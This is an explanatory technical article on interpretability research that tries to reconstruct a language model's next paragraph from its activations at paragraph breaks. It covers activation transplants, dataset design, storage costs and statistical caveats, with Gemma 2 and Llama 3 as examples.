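# Reading the next paragraph from a language model's activations at paragraph breaks

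## Language-model activations and the paragraph break

A language model is a program that continues a text one word at a time, computing how likely each possible next word is, picking one and adding it to the text. It can produce many coherent paragraphs this way, each with its own topic. Since about 2023, researchers have studied how much of the later text can be predicted from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, before it writes that text. Some of them save the activations at the blank line after a paragraph and try to reconstruct what the next paragraph will contain. They hope such methods will eventually help people monitor a model before it has written anything.

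### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Suppose someone asks a model for one paragraph about bread and one about lighthouses, and the model produces this:

> Bread rises because yeast makes gas. Warm dough rises faster.
>
> Lighthouses warn ships away from rocks. The oldest ones burned wood.

The model reads and writes this text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. "Lighthouses" might take two tokens or three, depending on the model. The blank line is two newline characters in a row, "\n\n", which models commonly treat as one token. Llama 3, though, combines a full stop and the double newline after it into a single token, as Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) note in *ParaScopes*.

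Most current language models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call the standard architecture in *Speech and Language Processing*. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-J-6B has 28 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers; Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. A token's vector, including everything the layers have added so far, is its residual stream, and the numbers in it at a given layer are its activations. Course notes from the Bau Lab credit the idea to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

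A layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token's stream into another's, while the feed-forward part (often "MLP") works on one token at a time, as teaching slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) put the division of labour. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) gives a compact form, which leaves out some rescaling. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the stream of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, then

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

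The subscript $1{:}i$ means that attention at token $i$ can draw only on the streams of tokens 1 to $i$. At "faster" it can fetch information from "dough" or from the instruction at the top, but not from "Lighthouses", which does not exist yet. So only the last token's stream can draw on the whole input. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses this fact to locate a different mechanism. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token.

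### Why look at the double newline

At the single token that separates the two paragraphs in the example, the one about bread is complete and no word of the one about lighthouses exists. The model computes its probabilities for the next token from the residual stream at this break, so any information that favours "Lighthouses" over a third sentence on yeast has to reach that stream by the last layer. Decoding the topic a few words later would be trivial because it would already be in the text, but at the break the most recent words are still about dough.

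There is some evidence that a language model's processing changes at a paragraph break. In *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024) had Gemma 2 9B write 50 texts for each of 20 pairs of topics, with one paragraph per topic. Averaged over the 1,000 texts, attention near the change of topic went almost exclusively to earlier tokens of the same paragraph. Through the first 18 layers, what attention added to the residual streams became more alike within a paragraph and less alike between the two. This difference faded from layer 30 onwards, and the researchers conjecture that this may be because both paragraphs end up with much the same form. The two topics in each text were unrelated, which makes a boundary easy to see, and an essay whose second paragraph develops the first might show a much weaker one. The measurements also concern text already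 written, so they leave open whether activations at the break carry information about the next paragraph.

The paragraph break may not be the right place to read activations for information about the next paragraph. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues call paragraph boundaries natural points to intervene, but acknowledge that sentences may be a better unit and that information about later text may be spread over many tokens.

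### The decodability hypothesis

"Planning" suggests deliberation, and there is no agreed test for deliberation in a language model. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues use a definition they can measure, in which a model plans at a given scale if some method can decode information about content at that scale from the activations before the model has generated it. They call this the Planning Decodability Hypothesis and apply it mainly to paragraphs, and briefly to the outline of a whole document. In the lighthouse example, the hypothesis holds at the paragraph scale if someone who has only the activations at the blank line can tell, better than chance, that the next paragraph is about lighthouses.

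The definition does not specify a mechanism, and it comes with two cautions. First, a sufficiently complex decoder may infer plans that are not in the activations, because it has learned which things tend to occur together. For example, if the activations encode only that the text is a recipe and that the list of ingredients has just ended, a decoder trained on enough recipes will still produce roughly correct cooking steps. A positive result therefore needs a comparison that shows where the content came from. Second, if a decoder finds nothing, the information may still be there in a form that the decoder cannot read, so a negative result is evidence only about that decoder.

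A model's activations can also contain information about later text without the model preparing for that text. The post *Distillation of Do Language Models Plan for Future Tokens* summarises work by Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) that distinguishes "pre-caching" from "breadcrumbs". In pre-caching, the network gives up some performance on the current token to help with later ones. In breadcrumbs, the computations for the current token also happen to help with later ones. They trained a GPT-2 model on ordinary language in a way that prevents pre-caching, and it performed about as well as a normally trained one, which suggests breadcrumbs. But they found pre-caching on synthetic data that rewarded preparation. Both pre-caching and breadcrumbs would satisfy the decodability hypothesis.

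An earlier LessWrong post, also titled *ParaScopes*, makes a related distinction between explicit and implicit steering. A model steers explicitly if it represents what a longer stretch of text should look like and returns to that after a disturbance. It steers implicitly if it follows well-learned steps from one state to the next, so a disturbance may send it somewhere else. The post interprets its own results as a better fit for implicit steering, which is a much weaker claim than most readers would expect from the word "planning".

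### Comparing texts: embeddings and cosine similarity

To say that a decoder does better than chance, one has to measure how close its output comes to the paragraph that the model really wrote. Word-for-word comparison is too strict, since two paragraphs about lighthouses may share few words. Both studies therefore rely on text embeddings, among other measures. A text embedding is a vector that a separate model computes for a whole passage, and its makers train that model so that passages of similar meaning get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures the agreement in direction:

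$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a similarity of about 0.71. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. The 2024 paper reports distances, where lower is better, and the 2025 paper reports similarities, where higher is better.

An activation is also a vector, but it is not a text embedding. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) argues that training a language model pulls its final activations towards the true next token. Training does not directly reward the model for giving similar sentences similar activations. The same work found that these activations predicted the next token 15 to 20 percentage points more accurately than vectors it pooled from the attention values, another part of the network. The cosine between the activation at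 the blank line and an embedding of the lighthouse paragraph would therefore be meaningless, because the numbers in the two vectors stand for different things. Researchers instead either let a model continue writing from the activation and embed the resulting text, or train a map from activations to embeddings.

### From single tokens to paragraphs

The paragraph experiments extend earlier work on single tokens. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether the activations at one token and one layer of GPT-J-6B can be used to predict tokens beyond the next one. Their example is the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", which the model continues with "New York". They tried two kinds of linear map from the activations to later predictions. They also transplanted the activations into a run on an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", and checked whether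 the model then continued as it had in the original run. In the most successful version, they replaced the unrelated prompt with ten vectors trained for the purpose.

At its best layer, the trained prompt recovered the token after the next one in 48.4% of 1,000 test cases. A bigram baseline, which guesses from counts of which tokens follow which, was right in 20.1%. The fixed prompts reached only 20.8%, so the receiving prompt strongly affects what a transplant appears to show. Accuracy was highest at the middle layers for this token and at the last layers for the immediately next token.

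Two features of the design limit what these figures show. The test cases came only from places where GPT-J-6B had predicted the next token correctly, and such places are probably easier than average. For the later tokens, the transplant methods also fed the original run's intermediate tokens back in, so the modified run received "New", for example, before it had to predict "York". The experiment covered one model, mostly English text, and at most four tokens, which is far shorter than a paragraph.

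Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) generalized the transplant in *Patchscopes*. The experimenter runs a model on a source prompt and saves the activations at one token and layer. They then insert those activations at a chosen token and layer during a second run, on a target prompt written to draw out an answer, and the model continues the text. The target run can use a different model, and a mapping function can transform the activations before they are inserted. Future Lens is the special case in which the model and the layer stay the same. With a target prompt that asks for a description, they tracked how a model processes the last token of "Alexander the Great". Activations from successive layers produced descriptions of Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally the king.

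They also explain that once the activations leave the source prompt, no further information from that prompt can enter. The computation after the transplant can still add information, so the output may contain things the activations did not hold. If a transplant from the blank line in the example yielded a paragraph on lighthouses with a correct remark on lenses, the topic must have come through the activations, barring a lucky guess, but the remark on lenses could have come from the model's general associations with lighthouses.

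Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues extended the transplant to whole paragraphs. They moved the activations of the double newline into a run that had no other context, and the resulting text was closer in meaning to the original paragraph than text from a model given that paragraph's first two tokens. They acknowledged a difficulty that their texts avoid, which is that in a cohesive text it is hard to separate information the model has retained from earlier sections from what it has already determined about the next one.

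### Three questions

The simplest question is how much of the next paragraph, if any, a decoder can recover from the activations at the break. In the example, it might recover the topic but miss the burning wood. Because the model samples tokens partly at random, two runs from the same blank line can produce different paragraphs, so even a perfect decoder would not reproduce the text exactly.

It is harder to tell whether the activations predict the next paragraph better than the text alone does. The instruction at the top contains the word "lighthouses", so anyone who reads it can guess the topic of the second paragraph without looking inside the model. The activations at the break are a fixed function of the preceding tokens, so they cannot contain anything about the next paragraph that those tokens do not determine. But they may make that information easier to extract. They may also reflect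 this model's habits, such as a tendency to open with ships and rocks, which an outside reader of the same words would have no reason to expect.

The model may not use the information a decoder finds. When it writes the lighthouse paragraph, it can attend to the blank line, but it can equally attend to the instruction and get the topic from there. The information at the break could then be easy to decode but have little effect on the paragraph. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, therefore distinguish what a probe can detect from what drives the output, and Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, do not call anything "planning" on the evidence of decoding alone.

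## Choosing the texts and recording the activations

Studying what the activations at a paragraph break contain requires many breaks, each paired with the paragraph the model wrote after it. The choice of texts can strongly affect the results. For example, if every paragraph opens with the name of its topic, a decoder can find the topic by predicting a single token. The published paragraph experiments used three kinds of prompt, all with small open models.

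### Two topics in one prompt

For the 1,000 two-topic texts described earlier, Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues told Gemma 2 9B how many words to write on each topic and ruled out headings and extra comments. They sampled the texts at a temperature of 0.3. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. If $s_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, the probability of that token at temperature $T$ is

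$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}.$$

At $T = 1$ the model samples from its ordinary probabilities. At $T = 0.3$, a token that was twice as likely as another becomes about ten times as likely ($2^{1/0.3} \approx 10$), so the 50 texts from one prompt tend to resemble each other.

With these prompts, the researcher knows where the topic changes and what it changes to, and can average measurements over many texts because they share one layout. A few texts came out wrong, for example by blending the two topics, and the researchers left them out of their attention measurements. The 1,000 texts cover only 20 pairs of topics, with 50 texts per pair. Those 50 are near-repeats of one prompt, so they provide much less evidence than 50 independent cases, and a significance test that treats them as independent will overstate the certainty of the result. The prompt also states the next topic,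 so it is especially important to compare the results with predictors that see only the text.

The paragraphs also tend to begin with the topic's name. In the 2024 paper's examples, the paragraph on renewable energy sources starts with "Renewable energy sources", and the one on recent findings in astrophysics starts with "Astrophysics". The model computes a paragraph's first token from the activations at the break, so in these cases next-token prediction alone reveals the topic.

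### Topics the model may not name

For later experiments in the same line of work, the researchers wrote 20 prompts that asked for a paragraph about X and then one about Y, without naming either topic in the text. A paragraph about lighthouses might then begin "Tall towers on rocky coasts". "Tall" fits trees and office blocks equally well, so a decoder that recovers ships and rocks has recovered more information than the next token.

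The model has to be able to follow the instruction. Llama 3.2 3B usually struggled to write about a subject without naming it, so the researchers used Gemma 2 9B for these tests. The prompt still contains the topic, and the instruction only keeps it out of the opening words.

A variant by Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues keeps the first paragraph's topic fixed instead. The model writes about cleaning a house and then about either polycystic kidney disease or monster trucks, so a consistent difference between the activations at the two breaks should come from the second topic. However, the prompt names its topics, and it gives only one pair.

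### Writing prompts made from web pages

Twenty pairs of topics are too few to train a map from activations to paragraph embeddings, so Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues generated a much larger dataset. They started with extracts from FineWeb-Edu. Hugging Face made FineWeb-Edu by using automated ratings of educational value to select text from FineWeb, its collection built from 96 snapshots of the Common Crawl web archive. Gemma 2 27B turned each extract into a writing prompt that gives a type of text, a title, a deliberately vague list of topics and an approximate length. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct then answered each prompt at a temperature of 0.3.

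One prompt in *fineweb gemma27b prompts*, a copy of a later version of the prompt set, asks for a three- or four-paragraph science article called "Green Flash Sunsets", on atmospheric phenomena and astronomy. Others ask for a wiki entry on nectarines or a 50-paragraph glossary of building terms. Such prompts let the model decide what each paragraph will be about, which is closer to ordinary use than a prompt that dictates two topics. Some prompts are defective, including a few that refer to "the provided text", which Llama never sees.

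The answers also contain invented facts. One example paragraph in the 2025 paper, about a poetry conference in Toronto, wrongly calls Margaret Atwood a Nobel laureate. These errors don't harm the experiment, because the decoder's target is the text the model wrote, whether or not it is true.

### Why the model's own text

When the model writes the text itself, the next paragraph is one that it was fairly likely to produce. Running the model over existing web pages and saving its activations at their paragraph breaks would be simpler, but somebody else wrote the paragraph after each break. If the bread paragraph came from a bakery's website, the next one might give the opening hours, while the activations at the blank line might indicate more advice on yeast. A decoder that recovered the advice would be reading the activations correctly but would still score poorly.

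The kind of text also affects how well upcoming words can be predicted from activations. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict later words from activations at the line break inside a rhyming couplet. They truncated the second line, let the model complete it greedily (always taking the most probable token) and stored the activations. The rhyme word came about eight tokens after the break on average, and the couplet probe predicted it far better than a probe trained on the Pile, a large collection of existing text, predicted words eight tokens ahead. Couplets also have to rhyme, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of using the model's own text. Still, it means that a result from one kind of text may not carry over to another.

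The drawback of text from a small model is that it is formulaic. In one example from the 2025 paper, the original paragraph and the one the transplant produced both open "In conclusion, the concept of", but the original is about meritocracy and the other is about nothingness. The transplant evidently carried over that the essay was ending, and in a dataset full of standard essays, that alone makes some of the wording match.

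### How large the dataset is

The two published accounts give dataset sizes that differ by a factor of ten. The earlier forum post reports 100,000 responses and about 1 million paragraphs, while the 2025 paper reports 1 million responses and about 10 million paragraphs. The researchers probably enlarged the dataset in between. At the end of January 2025, the first author's Hugging Face page listed sets of prompts, responses and split responses with 100,000 rows each, whereas the later prompt set has a million. Both accounts imply about ten paragraphs per response. The larger dataset matters less, since the researchers trained their map on only 100,000 samples.

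### What counts as a paragraph

The researchers split each response at every double newline and called each piece a paragraph. They report that this is usually a natural boundary, but it also produces pieces that few readers would call paragraphs. Nearly every response in the published data begins with its title, often in bold, which becomes a separate piece, and some responses have empty pieces before the title. List items separated by blank lines each become a paragraph, while a list with single newlines stays whole.

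Headings also appear in the decoded text. In one of five randomly chosen examples in the 2025 paper, the transplant produced only the bold heading "Expected outcomes:", whereas the original paragraph was a quotation from a company president. The researchers had a language model score the texts using a rubric whose lowest grade is for texts that contain only section headers or placeholder text.

Headings make some breaks much easier than others. If the heading "Lighthouses" is on its own line, a reader can guess the topic after the break from the heading alone, without activations. Responses have about ten pieces each and nearly all start with a title, so roughly one break in ten follows a title. The break before a heading is harder, but the target is only a few words long. An average over all breaks mixes these cases with the transitions between full paragraphs that the hypothesis is about.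 A researcher can set a minimum length for pieces, join each heading to the text below it, or report the kinds of break separately.

A response that reaches the maximum length is cut off in the middle of its final paragraph. *How Much is Left?* (2026), which trained probes to predict how many tokens remained in a response, kept only the responses that the model had ended by itself. For paragraph experiments, dropping the unfinished paragraph would be enough.

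Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not extend cleanly to mathematics, code and chemistry. Blank lines in a program, for example, often separate parts of a single thought.

### The token at the break

Llama 3 merges a double newline with the full stop before it into one token, so searching its output for the plain "\n\n" token will miss most paragraph breaks. The search will find mainly breaks that follow text without closing punctuation, such as a plain title, so the dataset will consist largely of the easy cases. *Paragraph Segmentation Revisited* (2025), a study of dividing transcribed speech into paragraphs, found that Qwen 2.5 also merges sentence-ending punctuation with the double newline, while Gemma 3 keeps the two separate. Gemma 2 also keeps them separate.

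The safest way to find paragraph breaks is to decode each generated token and mark those whose text contains a double newline. The search has to begin after the prompt, because the two-topic prompts also contain a double newline. It should use the tokens the model produced, because splitting the text and then tokenising the pieces turns Llama's single token ".\n\n" into a full stop and a separate double newline, a sequence the model never generated.

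The merger also changes what the activation represents. After the last word of a sentence, Gemma 2 writes a full stop and then either begins another sentence or writes a break. Llama 3 writes either "." or ".\n\n", so a single token ends the sentence and determines whether the paragraph ends too. Its activation at the break therefore belongs to a token that ends both a sentence and a paragraph, and experiments on Llama can't compare the full stop with the break. For this reason, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues switched to Gemma 2 9B when they tested the tokens around a break one by one.

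### Recording and storage

The usual procedure, used in *The Geometry of Thought* (2026), is to let the model generate a complete answer, then run it again over the prompt and answer together and save the activations. Since attention can't draw on later tokens, the second pass gives the same activations at each token as the original generation, apart from small rounding differences. The activation to save is the one at the break token, after the model has read it. If an indexing error shifts the position one token later, the saved activation belongs to the first word of the next paragraph and already contains part of the text to be predicted.

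A researcher can save the residual stream after each layer, or the separate outputs that attention and the MLP add to it. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the stream after the last layer $L$ is the starting vector $h_0$ plus everything that attention (MHA) and the MLP (FFN) have added:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\Delta_\ell^{\mathrm{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\mathrm{FFN}}\right).$$

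The separate outputs and the starting vector $h_0$ are enough to rebuild the stream at any layer. The separate outputs can't be recovered from the stream, because subtracting one layer's stream from the next gives only the sum of the two outputs. In models that normalise these outputs before adding them, the sum holds only for the normalised versions.

Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers and vectors of 3,072 numbers. The residual stream after every layer therefore comes to 28 × 3,072 = 86,016 numbers per break. At two bytes per number, in the format called float16, the storage needed is:

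| What is saved | Numbers per break | Size per break | 1 million breaks | 10 million breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after all 28 layers | 86,016 | 172 KB | 172 GB | 1.72 TB |
| Attention and MLP outputs, all layers | 172,032 | 344 KB | 344 GB | 3.44 TB |
| Attention and MLP outputs, last 12 layers | 73,728 | 147 KB | 147 GB | 1.47 TB |

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues trained their map on the outputs of the last 12 layers. Storing these for 100,000 samples takes about 15 GB, which fits on a laptop. Saving activations at every token instead of only at the breaks would take far more space. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) stored 32 layers of 4,096 numbers at 96 positions, which took about 25 MB per answer. Float16 is adequate for storage, but *The Geometry of Thought* converted its activations to the more precise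 float32 before any analysis to keep the calculations stable.

The 2024 paper retrieved its activations with Hugging Face's Transformers library, which returns a list of 29 sets of activations for a Llama model with 28 layers. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) documents that entry 0 is the input to the first layer, the middle entries are the raw residual stream, and the last entry has already gone through the model's final normalisation. If a researcher transplants the last entry as though it were raw, the model normalises it a second time. Subtracting the previous entry from the last one also doesn't give the last layer's contribution.

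### Attention across the change of topic

In the attention study described earlier, Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues found a boundary between the two paragraphs that faded in the late layers. How strongly this supports reading activations at the paragraph break depends on how they made the measurements.

They summed the attention weights over all the heads in each layer (a head is one of several attention units that work in parallel), then averaged over layers and texts. This average shows where most attention goes. If a single head fetched the word "lighthouses" from the instruction at the start of each new sentence, it would barely affect the average, though it could be what keeps the paragraph on topic. Models also tend to attend to recent tokens in any text, so some of the apparent boundary may be an effect of distance, and the paper gives no comparison with texts of the same length that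 stay on one topic.

The blurring from layer 30 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because cosine similarity is sensitive to anything the vectors have in common. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although their second numbers are opposite. If attention outputs in the late layers share a large component, perhaps one related to the text's general form, the vectors for two paragraphs will have a high cosine similarity even when the remaining numbers still identify their topics. Subtracting the average activation removes the shared part. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues did this in the 2025 work before they trained their map, which reads only late layers.

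## Transplanting the activation into an empty context

A transplant is a more direct test than attention patterns of whether the activations at the break contain anything about the next paragraph. In a 2024 workshop paper, Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues transplanted these activations into a run with no other text. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues reused the method in 2025 under the name Continuation ParaScope. The method needs no training, and its output is ordinary text that anyone can compare with the original paragraph.

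### The procedure

For the text on bread and lighthouses, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the prompt and the bread paragraph, up to and including the blank line, and save the residual stream at the blank line for every layer.
2. Start a second run on a blank context, which contains only the start token (a special token that opens every text) and a double newline.
3. While the model processes the double newline in the second run, overwrite its stream at every layer with the saved one.
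4. Let the model continue the text. The 2025 version stops after at most 128 tokens.

Let $b$ be the position of the blank line in the original text, and let a hat mark the streams of the second run, in which the double newline is token 2. If $x^{(l)}$ is again the stream at the start of layer $l$, and $x^{(L+1)}$ is the stream after the last layer, the overwriting is

$$\hat{x}_2^{(l)} \leftarrow x_b^{(l)} \qquad \text{for } l = 1, \dots, L+1.$$

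At $l = 1$ the residual stream contains only the token's embedding. In Gemma 2, the token is the same in the original text and the blank context, so copying the stream at this layer changes nothing. In Llama 3, the merged token ".\n\n" has a different embedding from the plain "\n\n" in the blank context. Copying only the attention and MLP outputs would therefore add them to the wrong embedding, while copying the whole stream avoids this problem.

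Pal and colleagues overwrote a single layer at a time. The layers above it then continue from the transplanted stream, but the layers below keep their values from the second run, so later tokens that attend to the position in those lower layers get no information from the original text. In the framework of Ghandeharioun and colleagues, the paragraph method uses the same model as source and target and copies the activations at every layer.

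Overwriting the double newline's activations only once while the model's cache is off can make the method look much weaker than it is. During generation, a model normally caches what later tokens need from each earlier token, so one overwrite lasts for the whole paragraph. Without the cache, the model recomputes the double newline at every step, and the researcher has to overwrite it each time or the transplant will affect only the first token. To check the code, the researcher can put the saved activations back into their own text, where they should change nothing. In the blank context, the probabilities for the first token should also equal those of the original run.

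### Why everything passes through one position

When the model writes token $t$ after the transplant, attention at layer $l$ computes

$$\tilde{x}_t^{(l)} = \hat{x}_t^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(\hat{x}_1^{(l)},\; x_b^{(l)},\; \hat{x}_3^{(l)}, \dots, \hat{x}_t^{(l)}\big).$$

The start token can attend only to itself, so its stream is the same in every text and contains nothing about bread or lighthouses. The model wrote tokens 3 to $t$ after the transplant. Only $x_b$ comes from the original run, where the model could attend to the instruction and the bread paragraph. The topic can reach the continuation directly, when later tokens attend to the break, or through the first generated token, which the model picks from the transplanted stream.

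Moving the break from the middle of a text to position 2 does little harm, because Gemma 2 and Llama 3 both encode position through the distance between tokens. Each generated token is as far from the break as the corresponding token was in the original text.

### The 2024 experiment

Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues applied the method to the 1,000 two-topic texts by Gemma 2 9B, transplanting the activations at the break between the topics. They also generated three sets of comparison texts without a transplant. In cheat-0, the model continued from the blank context alone. In cheat-1 and cheat-2, it also received the first one or two tokens of the true second paragraph. The paper calls these neutral0, neutral1 and neutral2. Generating all five sets of texts, including the originals, took 24 hours on two graphics cards.

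They then turned each text into a vector with all-mpnet-base-v2, an open text-embedding model, and measured the cosine distance to the original paragraph:

| Text | What the model received | Mean distance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat-0 | Blank context | 0.973 | 0.06 |
| Cheat-1 | Blank context and one true token | 0.616 | 0.293 |
| Cheat-2 | Blank context and two true tokens | 0.303 | 0.239 |
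| Transplant | Blank context with the saved activations | 0.214 | 0.210 |

Without help, the model wrote texts that had almost nothing in common with the originals. The transplants came closest to the originals on average. In a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, the transplants for each prompt fell in the same cluster as the originals, while the cheat-0 texts were scattered. With 20 prompts, this clustering shows that the transplants usually matched the right topic out of 20, which is much weaker evidence than matching the content.

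The standard deviation of the transplant distances is about as large as their mean. Distances can't be negative, so the average probably combines many very small distances with a smaller number of very large ones.

The difference between the transplant and cheat-2 is 0.089. A t-test on the two sets of distances gave t = −8.79 and p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. This is about what one gets by treating the 1,000 distances in each set as independent:

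$$\frac{0.214 - 0.303}{\sqrt{(0.210^2 + 0.239^2)/1000}} \approx -8.8.$$

But the 50 texts from each prompt resemble each other. If the distances for two texts from the same prompt have correlation $\rho$, the standard error of a mean grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 49\rho}$. At $\rho = 0.5$ the factor is about 5, and t shrinks to about −1.7, which would not pass the usual threshold. The true value of $\rho$ is unknown, and this calculation ignores that both sets share the same prompts, which would probably make the comparison more precise. A safer analysis would compute one average difference per prompt and test those 20 numbers. In a sign test, the transplant would have to beat cheat-2 on at least 15 of the 20 prompts to reach p < 0.05. The paper gives no results per prompt, so the transplant's advantage over cheat-2 is plausible but much less certain than the p-value implies.

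The experiment also lacks an upper limit on performance, which would be the distance between the original paragraph and a second one generated from the full original context. Without that distance, we can't tell how much of the 0.214 comes from the transplant failing. The 2025 paper added this comparison.

### The next-token leak

No later token attends to $x_b^{(L+1)}$, the stream after the last layer, so the model uses it only to compute the probabilities of the next token. Overwriting it therefore gives the second run the original model's probabilities for the first token. If the original model was about to write "Lighthouses", the model in the blank context will write it too. Any language model will then continue writing about lighthouses, so moving one word can look like moving the plan for a whole paragraph.

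Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues recognised this and added cheat-1 and cheat-2 to remove the advantage. Cheat-1 gives the baseline a slight advantage, because it supplies the next token the original run chose, whereas the transplant supplies only the probabilities for that token. The gap between cheat-1 (0.616) and the transplant (0.214) therefore shows that the break carries more than the next token. Cheat-2 shows that the second token accounts for most of the rest, at least in texts whose paragraphs tend to begin with the topic's name. The researchers conclude that the first two tokens of the paragraph seem to contain most, but not all, of the information in the break.

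The remaining 0.089 may come from the form of the text rather than its topic. The original paragraphs answered an instruction that set a length and ruled out headings. A model that sees only "Renewable energy" after a blank line has no such instruction and may begin a web page or a list. The activations at the break could plausibly encode that the text is a short, plain answer, and an embedding may reflect this difference in form. One could separate topic from form by transplanting the activations at the break of another two-topic text, with a different second topic, and then supplying the first two tokens of the true paragraph. Neither of the two paragraph papers did this.

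*Planning or Improvisation?*, a 2026 stress test of claims about planned rhymes, found a similar leak in poems. The researchers cut a poem at the newline that ends its third line and changed the activations there to push open models towards a chosen rhyme word. The models then wrote the fourth line. The intervention changed the next token, but the rest of the line followed from that token in the models' usual way. A rhyme at the end of a line is a narrower target than the topic of a paragraph, so the result does not settle what happens at a paragraph break. But it shows that an intervention at a newline can strongly change the next token without directly changing the ones after it.

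One way to reduce the leak is not to overwrite the last layers. Omitting only $x_b^{(L+1)}$ would change little, because later tokens could attend to the same activations as before and the last layer would probably compute much the same first token from its transplanted input. Omitting more, say the last 10 of Gemma's 42 layers, would force the model to work out the first token from $x_b^{(33)}$, with only the start token to attend to besides. If the continuation were still about lighthouses, the topic must have been present before the last layers turned it into a word.

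If the continuation loses the topic when the last layers are left out of the transplant, those layers might hold the topic, or they might normally get it from the instruction, which the blank context lacks. Even if the continuation stays on topic, the middle layers may already determine the first word, so this test helps to locate the information but can't show whether it goes beyond the next token. A better test of that would make every continuation begin with the same neutral word, such as "The", or use texts that do not name their topics. The layer-by-layer swaps in the 2025 paper showed a separate jump at the final layer, which the researchers attribute to the first token.

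### Transplants that lost the topic

The 2024 paper also reports some informal tests on more complex topics. The researchers tried dozens of examples and concluded that the break contains only enough information to capture part of such a topic. For "alternative energy storage", the original paragraph began "Alternative energy storage is now a crucial topic". All three printed transplants began "Alternative energy sources are becoming increasingly" and went on to discuss solar panels and wind. They kept "alternative energy" but lost "storage", the word that made the topic specific.

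For "astrophysics recent findings", the original began "Astrophysics has recently made strides". Two of the three transplants were about advances in artificial intelligence that can analyse data, and the third was about AI in healthcare. A transplant for renewable energy also discussed AI in healthcare, after opening with a disclaimer. Perhaps Gemma tends to write about this subject when it has little context.

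The astrophysics example is also strange because the original run started with "Astrophysics" and all three transplants started with "Recent". An exact copy of the final layer gives the transplant the same first-token probabilities as the original run. The difference could be chance, if both openings were likely, or the copy may not have been exact. The paper does not give the probabilities, which would have shown which explanation is right.

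Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues print five randomly selected examples from Llama 3.2 3B, and the transplant lost the subject in all of them:

| Original paragraph | Transplant |
|---|---|
| Understanding migraine triggers and managing symptoms | The importance of sleep and a regular sleep schedule |
| A poetry conference in Toronto in 2015 | A conference report with blanks for the year, place, field and speakers |
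| Startups and investors preparing for new rules | Recent developments in quantum computing |
| A conclusion about meritocracy | A conclusion about nothingness |
| A quotation from a company president | A heading, "Expected outcomes:" |

In four of the five cases, the transplant still produces a similar kind of paragraph to the original. The migraine paragraph and the sleep paragraph both start with "Understanding" and end by encouraging the reader to take action. The conference report has the expected parts (a date, a place, notable guests and lively discussions), but Llama wrote placeholders in square brackets, as in "The [Year] conference, held on [Date] at [Location]". Llama sometimes writes such placeholders even with its full context, and the original quotation from the company president is attributed to "[Name]". The transplant apparently conveyed that a conference report was due,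 but not which conference.

These are only five examples, and the overall results are better than they suggest, since 43% of the transplants were judged to be in a related field or closer. But the examples fit the idea that the activation at the break often contains the next paragraph's role in the text and only sometimes its subject. That would make sense if the model gets the subject from the title and instructions instead.

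A failed transplant is also only weak evidence that the information is missing. Pal and colleagues point out that a transplanted state may encode the information less prominently, so a fixed prompt does not bring it out. Their trained prompts recovered far more than their fixed ones. A blank context is about the plainest fixed prompt possible, and the paragraph studies did not try trained prompts.

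### Rescaling and repeated attempts

The researchers think most failures occur because the model loses the transplanted information as it writes. They suggest rescaling the activations to increase their influence, and generating several continuations and taking the best.

Rescaling is less straightforward than it sounds. In the transformer equations of *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026), attention reads the streams only after a normalisation, which in Llama and Gemma removes the overall size of a vector. Since the transplant overwrites every layer, doubling all the saved streams would leave both the first token's probabilities and everything later tokens can attend to unchanged. To have an effect, the rescaling must change the direction of the vectors. One option is to amplify only the difference between the saved stream and the one the blank context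 produces by itself,

$$\hat{x}_2^{(l)} \leftarrow \hat{x}_{2,\text{blank}}^{(l)} + \alpha\big(x_b^{(l)} - \hat{x}_{2,\text{blank}}^{(l)}\big), \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

Another option is to increase the attention that new tokens pay to the paragraph break. Either option could also push the model into states it never encounters in normal use, and its text might get worse.

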